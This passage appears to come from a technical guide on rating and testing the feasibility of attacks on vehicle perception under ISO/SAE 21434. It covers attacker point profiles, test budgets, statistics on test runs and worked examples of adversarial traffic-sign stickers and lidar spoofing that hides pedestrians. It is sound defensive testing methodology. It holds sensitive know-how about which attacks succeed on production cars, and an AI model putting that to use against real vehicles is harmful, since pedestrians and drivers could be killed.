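The same ordering applies to attackers. An expert with a month and professional vinyl can carry out any attack that a proficient person can with a week and a household printer. A test team with the expert's allowances therefore covers both, provided it also tries the simple attacks. Only maximal profiles need testing, meaning those that would exceed the points limit if any one factor rose by a level. This use of dominance and the counts below are proposals, not part of the standard.

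Two examples, with the factors in the order time, expertise, knowledge, window and equipment:

- (4, 6, 0, 4, 4) is an expert with a month, public knowledge, moderate access and specialized equipment. The sum is 18. One more level would bring it to 20 for expertise, 21 for knowledge or equipment, 24 for the window and 31 for time, so the profile is maximal under a limit of 19.
- (17, 0, 0, 1, 0) also sums to 18 and is also maximal. It describes a layman with six months, easy access and household equipment.

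Of the 375 profiles within 19 points, 75 are maximal.

#### Fixing the window first

The window of opportunity doesn't fit this scheme, because more points mean less access. Even if the testers ran all 75 profiles, they would miss some attackers with more access and fewer points.

The solution is to set the window of opportunity to the widest access the threat scenario allows, then look for maximal profiles in the other four factors. Narrower access then needs no separate test, because an attacker with the same skills and tools but less time at the sign can't do anything more. Breier and Hou's similar rule for hardware attacks takes the window from the attacker with the widest access who can still cause the damage.

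| Widest access in the threat scenario | Points left for the other factors | Maximal profiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited (0) | 19 | 22 |
| Easy (1) | 18 | 26 |
| Moderate (4) | 15 | 25 |
| Difficult (10) | 9 | 11 |

The manufacturer needs only one row of this table. If the attacker can choose any stop sign, that will usually be the row for easy access, which has 26 profiles.

#### Giving testers the real model

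Most of those 26 profiles differ in how much the attacker knows, and the manufacturer can avoid testing each level of knowledge separately by giving its testers the real model. If an attacker with confidential information fits within 19 points, the same attacker with only public information fits too. A team with that attacker's time, skill and tools, plus full access to the model, can do everything either attacker could.

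With easy access and knowledge set to 0, five maximal profiles remain for a target of low. The same calculation gives eight for TAF 1 and four for TAF 3. A stricter target needs fewer profiles because each one permits more, but the individual tests take longer.

Testers then need a substitute model only to repeat a test that the car has failed.

### Discarding profiles that make no sense

The points table permits any combination of levels, so some of the remaining profiles describe attackers who could not exist. Testers can discard a profile if two of its levels contradict each other, or if a level gives the attacker nothing useful for the attack being tested.

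Discarding a maximal profile also removes the test that covered the weaker profiles beneath it, some of which may be realistic. The tester should therefore lower the unrealistic level one step at a time until the profile is realistic or another test covers it, and write down the reason.

| Profile | Sum | Attacker | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 8, 0, 1, 9) | 19 | Experts from different fields who have one week and several purpose-built devices | Discard, because designing and building such devices takes longer than a week; with specialized equipment, the next row covers it |
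| (4, 8, 0, 1, 4) | 17 | Experts from different fields with a month and specialized equipment | Keep for combined attacks, such as a projected pattern |
| (4, 6, 0, 1, 7) | 18 | One expert with a month and a purpose-built device | Keep for sensor spoofing |
| (4, 3, 0, 1, 9) | 17 | A proficient attacker with a month and several purpose-built devices | Discard, because building them takes an expert; with one device, the row above covers it |
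| (17, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 18 | A layman with six months and household equipment | Shorten to the time needed to print published patterns |

A university laboratory may already own several purpose-built devices, so a team there could start work on the first day. If the manufacturer considers such a team realistic, the first profile should stay.

For a printed sticker, both kept profiles reduce to (4, 6, 0, 1, 4), an expert with a month and professional vinyl, because purpose-built electronics don't help and a sticker doesn't need experts from different fields. That profile totals 15 points. The attacker can't use the remaining 4 points, because the next step in time would add 13 and no other available upgrade would improve the sticker.

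The layman's six months add little for a similar reason. Someone who can only copy published patterns will finish in days, however long they have. The layman test is still worth running because the testers only have to print every published pattern they can find for that sign and drive past each one. The 375 profiles therefore reduce to two sticker tests, one for an expert and one for a layman.

### The biometric precedent

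Manufacturers of fingerprint readers and face recognition systems have a similar problem, since an attacker can hold almost anything in front of the sensor. Their industry sorts fakes into groups and tests each group.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing the detection of such fakes, calls the groups species. Testers make all the fakes in a species the same way but from different people's features, so silicone copies of fifty people's fingers form one species and gelatine copies form another. Testers report a separate error rate for each species, because an average would hide the weakness of a fingerprint reader that stopped nine species but accepted the tenth every time.

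The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login, also certifies biometric components. It sorts fakes into three levels by the time, expertise and equipment needed to make them, and by how hard the victim's features are to obtain. The last column below is a proposed comparison.

| FIDO level | Effort | Typical fakes | Similar perception attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Little time, no special skill, everyday equipment | Photo of a face on paper or a phone | Bag over a sign, household print of a published pattern |
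| B | More time, some practice, equipment that takes planning | Gelatine or silicone fingerprint, paper mask, video of a face | Adapted pattern in professional vinyl, image from a shop-bought projector |
| C | Long preparation, expert skill, specialist equipment | Realistic custom-made mask | Purpose-built device for spoofing one lidar model |

Certification tests use levels A and B. Much like TAF 1 or TAF 2, they check that easier attacks fail but allow for the possibility that a determined expert may succeed.

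A perception test can borrow the concept of species. Printed stickers, retroreflective film, projected images and flickering lamps would each be a species, and a car would have to withstand each separately. These species would also give perception testers the starting list they lack.

The comparison has a limit. Two competent laboratories will make similar silicone fingers because they are copying something that exists. An adversarial patch comes from a search against a particular model, and one laboratory may find a pattern that another misses. Testing a species of patch therefore requires a search for effective patterns as well as a recipe for making the patch.

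### Deciding whether the car passed

The criterion for whether the team's best attack works should describe what the vehicle does. For the stop-sign sticker, the attack could count as successful if the car crosses the stop line at more than 5 km/h. If the detector loses the sign for a few frames but the car still stops, the attack hasn't succeeded, although the engineers should record the lapse because a better pattern might lengthen it.

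Safety drivers complicate this, since they will brake before a dangerous crossing. One solution is to count the attack as successful if, when the driver braked, the car was already too close to the line to stop by itself. At 50 km/h, with automatic braking at 6 m/s², that point is about 16 m before the line. A car that only displays signs on the dashboard needs another criterion, such as a missing warning, and probably a lower impact rating.

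The team should also drive the same route past an unaltered sign. If the car misses the unaltered sign in one run out of ten, a similar failure rate with the sticker doesn't show that the sticker had any effect.

#### How many runs

An attack that fails once may work the next time, so the test needs enough runs to rule out a given success rate. If the attack succeeds with probability p in each run, the chance that it fails in all n runs is:

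(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 5% and n = 59, this comes to 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048. An attack that works 5% of the time or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of failing in all 59 runs. If the car withstands every run, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%. With 58 runs the chance is 0.051, just too high. Other rates need other numbers:

| Success rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Runs needed without a single success |
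| --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Whether 5% is low enough depends on traffic. Suppose 200 cars of the tested type pass a sign every day and the sticker stays up for 30 days. At a success rate of 4%, the attack would succeed in about 240 of those 6,000 passes. The 59 runs don't rule out that rate, and an attack that works 2% of the time has about a 30% chance of failing in all 59. If the impact is severe, 299 runs are easier to justify.

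The calculation assumes independent runs. If a team puts a sticker on a sign and drives past it 59 times in one afternoon, every run shares the same placement, light and car, so the result is closer to one run repeated 59 times. Testers should remove and replace the sticker between runs, print several copies, and spread the runs over different days and more than one car. They should also test only in conditions the attacker might choose. An attacker who can wait for dusk will do so, and a sticker that works only at dusk may look weak in an average over the whole day.

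These runs measure a finished attack, so they don't count against the attacker's limit on trials. They must also be new runs, because if the team tries twenty patterns and chooses the one that worked best, that pattern's earlier successes partly reflect luck.

#### When one run goes wrong

If the attack succeeds even once, 59 runs no longer support the 5% claim. A plan that allows one success needs 93 runs for the same confidence. The team has to choose the plan before it starts testing. If it aims for 59 clean runs, sees one success and then continues to 93, the car gets two chances to pass. For an attack that works exactly 5% of the time, this raises the probability of wrongly accepting the car from 4.8% to 7.5%.

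Testing several attacks has a similar effect. With five attacks and 95% confidence in each result, the chance that at least one result is wrong can approach 25%. Raising the confidence for each attack to 99% keeps that chance at or below 5%. This requires 90 clean runs per attack, or 450 in total.

The team should investigate every successful attack, even if the statistical pass criterion allows some. If an attack succeeded because the sun was low and the sign was wet, an attacker can wait for those conditions, so the team should run a new test series under them.

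### When the team finds nothing

These numbers apply only to the attack that the team tested. After 59 clean runs, the team has evidence about one pattern, printed one way, on one kind of sign. Another pattern of the same size might work every time. More runs wouldn't rule that out, because they would only measure the first pattern more precisely.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If a team's attack succeeds within 15 points, its feasibility is at least medium, and no later test can change that unless the car changes. If the team finds nothing, the car may be resistant, or the team may have been unlucky or unskilled. When Hamon and Junklewitz couldn't make GRAPHITE work reliably on a real sign, that didn't show whether a third researcher, or the same two with another month, would have succeeded.

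Testers can at least check the quality of the search. One proposed method is to have the same team attack, under the same limits, an older version of the perception software with a known weakness. If the team can't beat the old version, its failure against the new one is very weak evidence that the new one can resist attack. A second, independent team also helps, particularly if it starts with a different type of attack. The report should list what each team tried, including design rounds, computing hours and substitute models, so that readers can tell how much of the time went into serious work rather than waiting for attacks to be printed.

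### No credit without evidence

A manufacturer has to enter a rating before the tests are finished. Breier and Hou point out that rating a hardware attack's feasibility as very low amounts to claiming that the hardware resists it, whether or not anyone has checked. Under their rule, a control unit gets no credit for resistance until the required evidence exists. Until then, the analyst rates the attack as if someone were repeating a known procedure on an unprotected unit.

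The required evidence depends on the impact and on how far the effect reaches. The effect reaches beyond the attacked unit if, for example, many vehicles share a stolen key or the attack defeats a check that other controls depend on.

| Impact | Effect stays within the attacked unit | Effect reaches further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | Argument is enough | Argument is enough |
| Moderate | Argument is enough | Documents |
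| Major or severe | Documents | Test results |

"Documents" here means a summary of an evaluation that covers the exact function and configuration. Test results must come from hardware and software representative of production, and analysts must be able to review them. If someone has published an attack on the same family of components, the manufacturer needs test results, not just documents.

A description of a countermeasure counts as neither. Breier and Hou cite a cipher protected by a check that catches single-bit errors but can miss the errors caused when a laser flips several neighbouring bits at once. An evaluation summary can change a rating greatly. In their worked example, an attack on a security module scores 27 points when the supplier provides a summary and 8 when it doesn't. If the impact is severe, the risk value is 2 with the summary and 5 without it.

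Their rules are for control units, but the reasoning applies fairly directly to perception. Because cars of one type usually share their perception software, most perception attacks with major or severe impact belong in the "test results" cell. A supplier's statement that it trained the detector on adversarial images, or that radar checks the camera, would earn no credit by itself. Until someone tests the car, the stop-sign sticker attack keeps the follower's 11 points, a high feasibility rating and a risk value of 5.

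A passed test also can't support a better rating than the target it was designed for. Suppose the target is low, and the expert team works for a month within the 15-point profile without finding an attack. The result supports a rating of low. Concluding that an attacker would need longer than a month would raise the time points from 4 to 17 and the total to 28, making the rating very low, but nobody tested an attacker with five weeks.

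## Two worked examples: an altered speed-limit sign and a spoofed lidar

Each example below goes from the damage scenario to the rating after the test. The cars, point scores and final test outcomes are assumptions chosen to show the method, but the published experiments used to check them are real.

### A 30 km/h sign that a car reads as 80

The car in this example adopts the speed limit from each sign it passes. An attacker studies a donor unit, designs a pattern, prints it and sticks it on a 30 km/h sign near a school. The attack path ends when a passing car accepts 80 km/h as the limit. The car then speeds up and hits a child crossing the road, so the impact is rated severe.

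| Factor | First attacker | Follower | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 4 | 0 | Up to a month to design the pattern; a day to copy it |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | Writing an attack for this car; adjusting a published one to the sign |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | A donor unit and public models are enough |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | The sign is on a quiet road |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | Household printer |
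| Total and rating | 11, high | 4, high | |

High feasibility and severe impact give a risk value of 5. The manufacturer wants 3, so it sets a target feasibility rating of low, which means the car has to withstand every attack that scores 19 points or fewer.

Some evidence supports the expert level. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published sign attacks whose inventors had not released their code. They worked from the papers and consulted the original researchers. Against research models, two of the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the originals, and the third succeeded more often.

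The month is harder to support. Computing probably takes little of it, since the method in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* generates a pattern in 27 minutes. Most of the time would be spent printing, driving past the sign and revising.

### Sign attacks on production cars

Wang and colleagues then tried the three attacks on four production cars from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They designed their patches to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, using two public models and without access to the cars' software. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 m from the sign, and ran each test three times.

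Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 failed in every run, including all 18 with speed-limit signs. The other two, both against stop signs on the same car, worked in all three runs. The original papers reported an average success rate of 52% for these attacks on models they were not designed for.

So published patterns don't carry over easily to production cars, and a follower who downloads one today may well fail. The evidence is weaker for any single combination, because an attack that works 63% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row.

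#### How memory and speed affect the result

One likely reason for the failures is that many cars store signs in memory. To test this, the researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign in every run.

They also modelled the effect. Suppose a car can see a sign over a distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to memorise what it sees. The number of chances it gets to read the sign is:

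m = d ÷ (v × t)

An attack that hides a sign has to work at all m chances. If it works with probability f each time, its overall success rate is fᵐ. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so its overall success rate is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. For f = 50% and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the false-sign attack succeeds 97% of the time.

With d = 50 m and t = 1 second, the model gives a car about 22 chances to read the sign at 5 mph but fewer than 4 at 50 km/h. A patch that hides the sign 80% of the time at each chance would succeed in under 1% of passes at 5 mph and in about 45% at 50 km/h. These figures are rough because the chances aren't really independent, but a slow test clearly favours the car when the attacker wants to hide a sign.

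An average over distance can be just as misleading. One of the three attacks, designed with full access to a research model, hid a stop sign in 57% of frames between 0 and 30 m, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 m. A car that remembers signs it has detected therefore has a good chance of reading the sign at that closer range. Allowing for this memory, Wang and colleagues estimate an overall success rate of 6.6%.

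#### Changing a number

None of these tests changed the number on a sign. For an attack that does, the distance at which the pattern has to work depends on which reading the car keeps. If the car keeps the first reading, the pattern has to work from the moment the sign becomes readable. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, the pattern may only have to work close up. Testers can find out which reading the car keeps by showing the donor unit an ordinary 30 sign and then an ordinary 80 sign in the same place.

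False signs have worked much better on production cars. The *T2I-Based* attack uses posters that resemble graffiti or advertising. Two commercial cars recognized them as a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of passes. The researchers ran ten passes per scenario on a sunny afternoon and moved the car away after each one to clear its memory.

A poster that the car reads as 80 would cause the same damage as an altered 30 sign. The attacker could put it on their own parked van, which gives unlimited access and lowers the first attacker's total to 10. The experiment doesn't show that a false 80 would work, but testers should still test one.

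### A budget for the sign

Using professional vinyl brings the expert's total to 15 points, which is still within the limit, so the test has to allow vinyl even though the original attack path uses paper. The numbers below are proposals, and most come from the level tables in earlier sections.

| Field | Expert team | Follower team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered area | At most 20% of the sign's face, with the 30 still readable | Same |
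| Material | Matt paper or professional vinyl | Household print on paper |
| Access | 30 minutes per visit | 30 minutes in total |
| Placements | 10 | 1 |
| Trials before the final runs | 10 design rounds with 50 outdoor passes; 260,000 pictures shown to a donor unit | None |
| Computing | 720 hours on one graphics card | None beyond adjusting the pattern |
| Knowledge of the model | Full access; substitute models only in a repeat test | Published procedure |
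| Time before removal | 30 days, in any weather | Same |

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides an experimental reference point for the area limit. Two paper bars covered about 19% of a Speed Limit 35 sign, and four image models tested on photographs from four distances read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. On a round sign 60 cm across, 20% of the area is about 0.057 m², slightly less than an A4 sheet.

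But all the photographs were taken from less than 5 m away, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in about a third of a second. The experiment makes 20% a plausible size for an effective pattern but doesn't show that such a pattern would work over a whole approach.

Thirty minutes is enough time to cover the whole sign, so the area limit is there only to keep the sign's 30 readable to people. Without that limit, the best attack would be to paste a printed 80 over the sign. A layman could do this in a day without an adversarial pattern, and the attack would total 1 point.

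That is a separate attack path, and testers should try it first. They should also try the reflected sunlight that Gupta and Passerone describe, and give retroreflective film its own budget.

### Test result and new rating for the sign

Suppose the car accepts the pasted 80 in every run. After 18 days, in its sixth design round, the expert team, with full access to the model, also finds a pattern that makes the car adopt 80 in 9 of 20 passes. The team then repeats the work using only substitute models and plain paper, and succeeds in 5 of 20. The car adopts the correct limit in all 20 passes with an unaltered sign.

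The repeat test confirms the first attacker's 11 points, so the rating stays high and the car misses its target. If the attack had worked only with full access, the attacker would have needed the real parameters. The rating would then be medium, and the car would still miss its target.

The manufacturer now has to add a control, correct the rating if one of the scores was wrong, or accept the risk and record why. Correcting the rating isn't justified here, because the team carried out the attack within its limits. Accepting a risk value of 5 for a crash near a school would be hard to defend.

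#### Choosing a control and testing again

The obvious control is a more robust sign-recognition model. The defence in *Distilling Vision-Language Models* raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16. However, the researchers designed their patches against fixed models rather than the defended one, and they did not test attackers with direct access to the model, leaving that for future work. The improvement alone therefore can't justify a better rating. A more robust model would also still correctly read a pasted 80 as 80.

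Comparing the sign with a map would counter more of the attack paths. If a sign shows a higher limit than the map, the car could keep the lower limit until the driver confirms the change. This would work against the pattern, the pasted sign, the poster and the reflected sunlight, as long as the map is right.

The retest has to give the attackers another month and tell them about the control. They should look for a road where the map has no limit or an outdated one, because a real attacker can choose which sign to alter. If they find no attack that works, and the car then passes 59 new runs against the best candidate of each type, the rating becomes low and the risk value falls to 3, which meets the target.

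If the team finds a road with a missing limit, the pasted 80 works there and the rating returns to high. The manufacturer would then need a rule for such roads, for example keeping the last confirmed limit.

### If someone disputes a score for the sign

The table shows the effect of changing one score at a time, before the manufacturer adds the control. The follower starts with a finished pattern, so disputes about its design time or the information it required affect only the first attacker's scores.

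| Disputed score | First attacker | Follower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11, high | 4, high |
| Design takes five weeks (time 17) | 24, low | 4, high |
| Design needs confidential parameters (knowledge 7) | 18, medium | 4, high |
| Sign is on an ordinary street (window 4) | 14, medium | 7, high |
| Pattern needs professional vinyl (equipment 4) | 15, medium | 8, high |

Each of these changes moves the first attacker out of the high-feasibility band, but none of them moves the follower out of it. On the knowledge scale that Kühr and colleagues use, a white-box design would give the first attacker a score of 22, which is a low feasibility rating.

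Most of these arguments stop mattering once a working pattern is public, so it is more useful to test whether any published pattern works on this car. Testers can do this in a few days, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that they may often find none that works.

### A pedestrian that a lidar fails to report

The second car is driverless and relies mainly on lidar to detect pedestrians. An attacker at the roadside aims a laser at the lidar and overwhelms the sensor's own pulses. The measurements of a pedestrian disappear, so the car doesn't brake and hits them. The impact rating is severe. The attacker has to study the sensor, prepare a device that can follow a moving car, set it up near the road and operate it as the car approaches.

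| Factor | First attacker | Follower | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 | Up to a month to adapt a published method; a week to set up a finished device |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | Adapting the attack to this sensor; following instructions |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | Public documents and a donor unit |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | Ordinary street |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | Lasers and instruments on open sale |
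| Total and rating | 18, medium | 12, high | |

The follower's score applies only if somebody sells or shares a finished device with instructions. Otherwise, the first attacker's rating applies and the risk value is 4. Such a device would raise the risk value to 5. The target rating is again low, which gives a risk value of 3.

### Lidar spoofing at 60 km/h

Until recently, researchers had tested such attacks mostly indoors or on very slow vehicles. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested them at up to 60 km/h on a straight, flat private road. They placed their device 2 m from the lane, with a pedestrian 10 m in front of it, also beside the lane. A car with a lidar on its roof approached from up to 110 m away. They recorded four runs at each of six speeds.

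The Hesai AT128, one of the two sensors in the removal tests, has pulse fingerprinting, which helps a lidar recognise its own pulses and ignore others. The table gives the results at 60 km/h. The "missed anyway" columns show how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: hidden by attack | Livox Horizon: missed anyway | Hesai AT128: hidden by attack | Hesai AT128: missed anyway |
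| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The first sensor's result is strong evidence, because the braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 m, not counting reaction time, and the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was that close. The second sensor's result is harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack, so the 50% can't count as a success for the attacker.

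Sato and colleagues also attacked a small automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, false lidar points made the vehicle stop for a wall that didn't exist. These were slow tests on an older sensor, but they show that lidar spoofing can affect a vehicle's driving decisions.

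The attacks need no access to the car's perception model, so the experiments support a knowledge score of 0, but they don't show that the method could be invented in one month. Nine researchers from two universities worked on it, and they had presented slower versions in 2024 before publishing the full system in 2025. Inventing it would probably score 17 for time, which would raise the total from 18 to 31 and make the feasibility rating very low. The total of 18 applies only to an expert who starts from published work.

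### A budget for the lidar

Outdoor laser tests are slow and need a closed road, so most of the search can take place in simulation. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model. It added simulated attacks, with limits taken from physical experiments, to 195 recorded drives and tested nine detectors.

Their results show why a budget needs a range and not just a maximum. When the attack removed every point in a 20° sector, it hid the target vehicle from the nine detectors in 94–100% of cases. In a 60° sector, it removed only 90% of the points, and the success rate fell to 50–77%. A team allowed to test only the widest sector would have used the weaker attack.

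| Field | Limit for the expert team | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emitter | Products on open sale, up to €5,000 each, with the rated output on record | Specialized equipment |
| Distance | From 110 m down to 10 m from the moving car | Sato and colleagues; moderate access |
| Exposure | 3 seconds per pass | Moderate access |
| Hidden sector | 10–60° wide and 16° high, with 90–100% of points removed | Zhang and colleagues |
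| False points | Up to 1,000 per scan | Both studies |
| Setup | 5 minutes per visit, 3 placements | Moderate access |
| Trials | 10 design rounds, 50 outdoor passes | One month |
| Knowledge | Public documents and a donor unit | Public knowledge |

Three seconds is a reasonable exposure limit. A car at 60 km/h takes that long to go from 70 m to 20 m away from the pedestrian, and the simulated attacks last 3.2 seconds. The 10 m distance also fits the experiment, because the car would reach the pedestrian before getting any closer to the device. Five minutes for setup is much less certain. Nobody interrupts the work on a private road, so testers should time how long it takes to unpack and align the equipment.

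The simulated success rates count only scans in which the attack fires. A real device sometimes misses a scan, and even detectors that combine several scans rely heavily on the latest one. In one simulated case, the success rate dropped from about 90% to 15% with the first clean scan. The final outdoor runs should therefore measure whether the car brakes, since a brief lapse in the attack may be enough for it to avoid the pedestrian.

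Testers also should not assume that a camera will make up for the missing lidar points. The only detector in the simulation that combined camera and lidar data missed the target in every case at 20°.

### The equipment dispute

The equipment score is the most open to dispute. Sato and colleagues built their device from off-the-shelf parts for about $2,300 and used another $11,400 worth of laboratory instruments and computing, which supports a rating of specialized. But nobody sells the assembled device, and someone has to design, align and program it. Bespoke is therefore the better rating under the rule proposed earlier, which is to use the highest level that price, availability or building work suggests.

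| Disputed score | First attacker | Follower with a finished device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18, medium | 12, high |
| Equipment is bespoke (7) | 21, low | 15, medium |
| Design needs experts from different fields (8) | 20, low | 12, high |
| Adapting the method takes five weeks (time 17) | 31, very low | 12, high |
| Attack takes place on a quiet road (window 1) | 15, medium | 9, high |

The first attacker is inside the test limit of 19 with a score of 18 points and outside it with 21, so whether the manufacturer tests against the laser depends on the interpretation of one word. When the impact is severe, the manufacturer should run the test under either interpretation.

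A laser may not even be necessary. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), attacks with mirrors could both remove lidar objects and add false ones.

Mirrors are standard equipment, so with the other scores unchanged, the first attacker would total 14, a medium feasibility rating. A later attacker who could copy the arrangement in a day would total 7, a high feasibility rating. Both totals rest on assumed scores, but either one puts the mirror within the test limit, regardless of how the laser dispute is resolved.

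### Test result and new rating for the lidar

Suppose the analyst settles on specialized equipment before the test. The expert team has its device working after 26 days. In the final runs, a car approaches a dummy pedestrian at 50 km/h and fails to brake in 7 of 20 passes. Without the attack, it brakes in all 20. The result confirms a rating of at least medium, and the car fails to meet its target.

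Rescoring the equipment as bespoke is legitimate only if the team used something outside the agreed level, such as a custom-made laser. Otherwise the original level should stand, because the only new fact is that the attack worked. Rescoring would raise the total to 21, and the car would meet its target without any change to the car itself.

The manufacturer could also accept the risk value of 4, for instance for a small trial fleet on a closed site where strangers can't set up a laser. On public roads it needs a control. Several are possible:

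- Sato and colleagues recommend detecting the random pattern that jamming leaves in the lidar data, and slowing down when it appears. The same researchers returned to detection in a journal article, Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*.
- *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) proposes rebuilding the scene from the full waveform of the returning light, since the jammed points themselves are close to random noise.
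- Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, use motion sensors to detect spoofing that shifts the car's estimate of its own position. That addresses a different threat scenario, so it wouldn't bring the pedestrian back.

The manufacturer has to repeat the tests for false objects as well as hidden ones, whichever control it chooses. Zhang and colleagues added a memory of the scene to one detector. With a 60° sector, the success rate for hiding an object fell from 87% to 82%. In one of the tests with false objects, the attack's success rate rose from 24% to 30%.

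Suppose the manufacturer designs the car to detect jamming and slow down. In the retest, the laser still hides the dummy, but the car detects the interference, slows gently and stops in time in all 59 runs. The attack is as easy as before, so its feasibility rating stays medium. The damage changes because the car now stops in traffic instead of hitting a pedestrian. If analysts rate that impact as moderate, the risk value is 2, and it would be 3 if a finished device went on sale.

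The attacker can still stop cars at will, and a driver behind might not react in time. If analysts rate such a collision as major, the risk value is 3 at medium feasibility, which meets the manufacturer's goal. A finished device would raise the risk value to 4, and the manufacturer would have to reduce the risk again or justify accepting it.

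## What the five factors leave out

In the speed-limit example, the altered sign fooled the car in 5 of 20 passes when the team used only substitute models and plain paper. That result confirmed the first attacker's 11 points, but the score would also have been 11 if the sign had fooled the car in all 20. The five factors measure what an attacker needs to carry out the attack. Even with more carefully chosen levels, they don't cover how strongly the attack affects the car, how often it works, how many cars it reaches or whether anyone notices.

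### Effort and effect

An attack with more points isn't necessarily stronger. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* reports the points and effect of seven attacks on a simulated lane-keeping system. The attacker falsifies the position signal on the car's internal network, so these aren't perception attacks, but they show that effort and effect are only loosely related.

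| What the attacker does to the position signal | Points | Largest departure from the intended path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a small, gradual error, using confidential design data | 21 | 1.25 m |
| Adds a similar error, using only recorded traffic | 8 | 1.25 m |
| Replays an old recording | 8 | 23 m |
| Sends random values | 1 | 25 m |
| Freezes the value | 1 | 64 m |
| Blocks the signal | 1 | 1.02 m |
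| Adds random noise | 1 | 0.16 m |

The 64 m figure is impossible because at 5.6 m/s the car covers only about 53 m during the attack. The simplified vehicle model probably exaggerates large swerves. Even without that row, the attack with the most points has one of the smallest effects, and the 1-point attacks range from harmless to very dangerous.

A sticker attack with a higher score can be less effective. A layman who tapes plain paper over a stop sign on a quiet road scores 1 point and hides the sign completely. An expert who spends a month on a 5 cm patch, using confidential parameters and professional vinyl, scores 22 points and may hide the sign only some of the time.

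This is less of a problem for a test limit than for a single attack. An expert with a month can also tape paper over a sign, so if the window of opportunity is fixed, raising the points limit adds attacks and removes none, and the strongest attack within the limit can't get weaker. If the strongest attack found in a test does get weaker, the better-equipped team probably searched badly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls this result "hardness inversion" and treats it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. One example is a defence that appears to resist attackers with full access to the model better than attackers without it.

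The impact rating measures an attack's effect only in broad steps. In the lane-keeping study, any sustained departure from the lane counts as severe, so departures of 1.25 m and 25 m get the same rating. That is reasonable for a risk value, because either could kill someone, but it hides progress between software versions.

Testers can show that progress by recording the smallest artefact that still causes the damage. They could start with the largest sticker the budget allows and halve its area until the attack no longer works. If the old software fails with 0.03 m² of vinyl and the new software fails only when the sticker is at least 0.12 m², the new version is better, even though both stickers may score the same number of points.

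### How often the attack works

For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou account for unreliability through elapsed time. The voltage attack that copied a control unit's software took roughly 300,000 attempts, but it scores only 1 point for time because those attempts took about three days. An attack whose attempts nearly always fail can still be easy if the attacker can repeat them quickly and in private.

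This approach also works for a roadside laser, because the attacker has to be there for every attempt. Suppose the laser succeeds in 1% of passes and the attacker can try it on 20 cars in an evening. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 299 passes, or 15 evenings. With 26 days of preparation, the total is 41 days, which is past the one-month threshold where the points for elapsed time jump. This would raise the first attacker in the lidar example from 18 points to 31 and lower the feasibility rating from medium to very low.

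The five factors don't account for how often a sticker works. The attacker leaves after placing it, so a sticker that works in 1% of passes takes no more effort than one that works every time. The difference matters most if the attacker is targeting a particular driver. If that driver passes once a day and the sticker stays up for 30 days, a 1% success rate gives the attacker a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

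Published success rates are a poor guide to how well an attack will work on a particular car. Wang and colleagues rebuilt three sign attacks with originally reported success rates of 19%, 46% and 90%, an average of 52%. The two attacks with the lower rates worked on a production car, but the attack with the 90% rate never worked.

An attack's success rate also depends on the test conditions. In the simulations by Hamon and Junklewitz, the average success rate fell from 70% to 54% when they darkened the picture and to 35% when they brightened it. A reported success rate should therefore include the test conditions, for example "5 of 20 passes, dry road, afternoon sun".

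Unreliable attacks also make it harder to repeat a test. Under the Common Criteria manual, test records should be detailed enough for another evaluator to get an equivalent result. Suppose a sticker works in 5% of passes and two laboratories each make 20 passes. There is a 46% chance that one laboratory sees at least one success and the other sees none, even if both do everything correctly. The laboratories should compare success rates, with the uncertainty stated, before concluding that their results disagree.

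### How many vehicles the attack reaches

A sticker affects every susceptible car that passes it, but an attacker tracking cars with a laser has to attack them one at a time. The example below assumes that 200 cars of the target type pass each day, or about 8 an hour.

| | Sticker on a sign | Tracked laser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time in use | 30 days | 1 hour |
| Passes | 6,000 | 8 |
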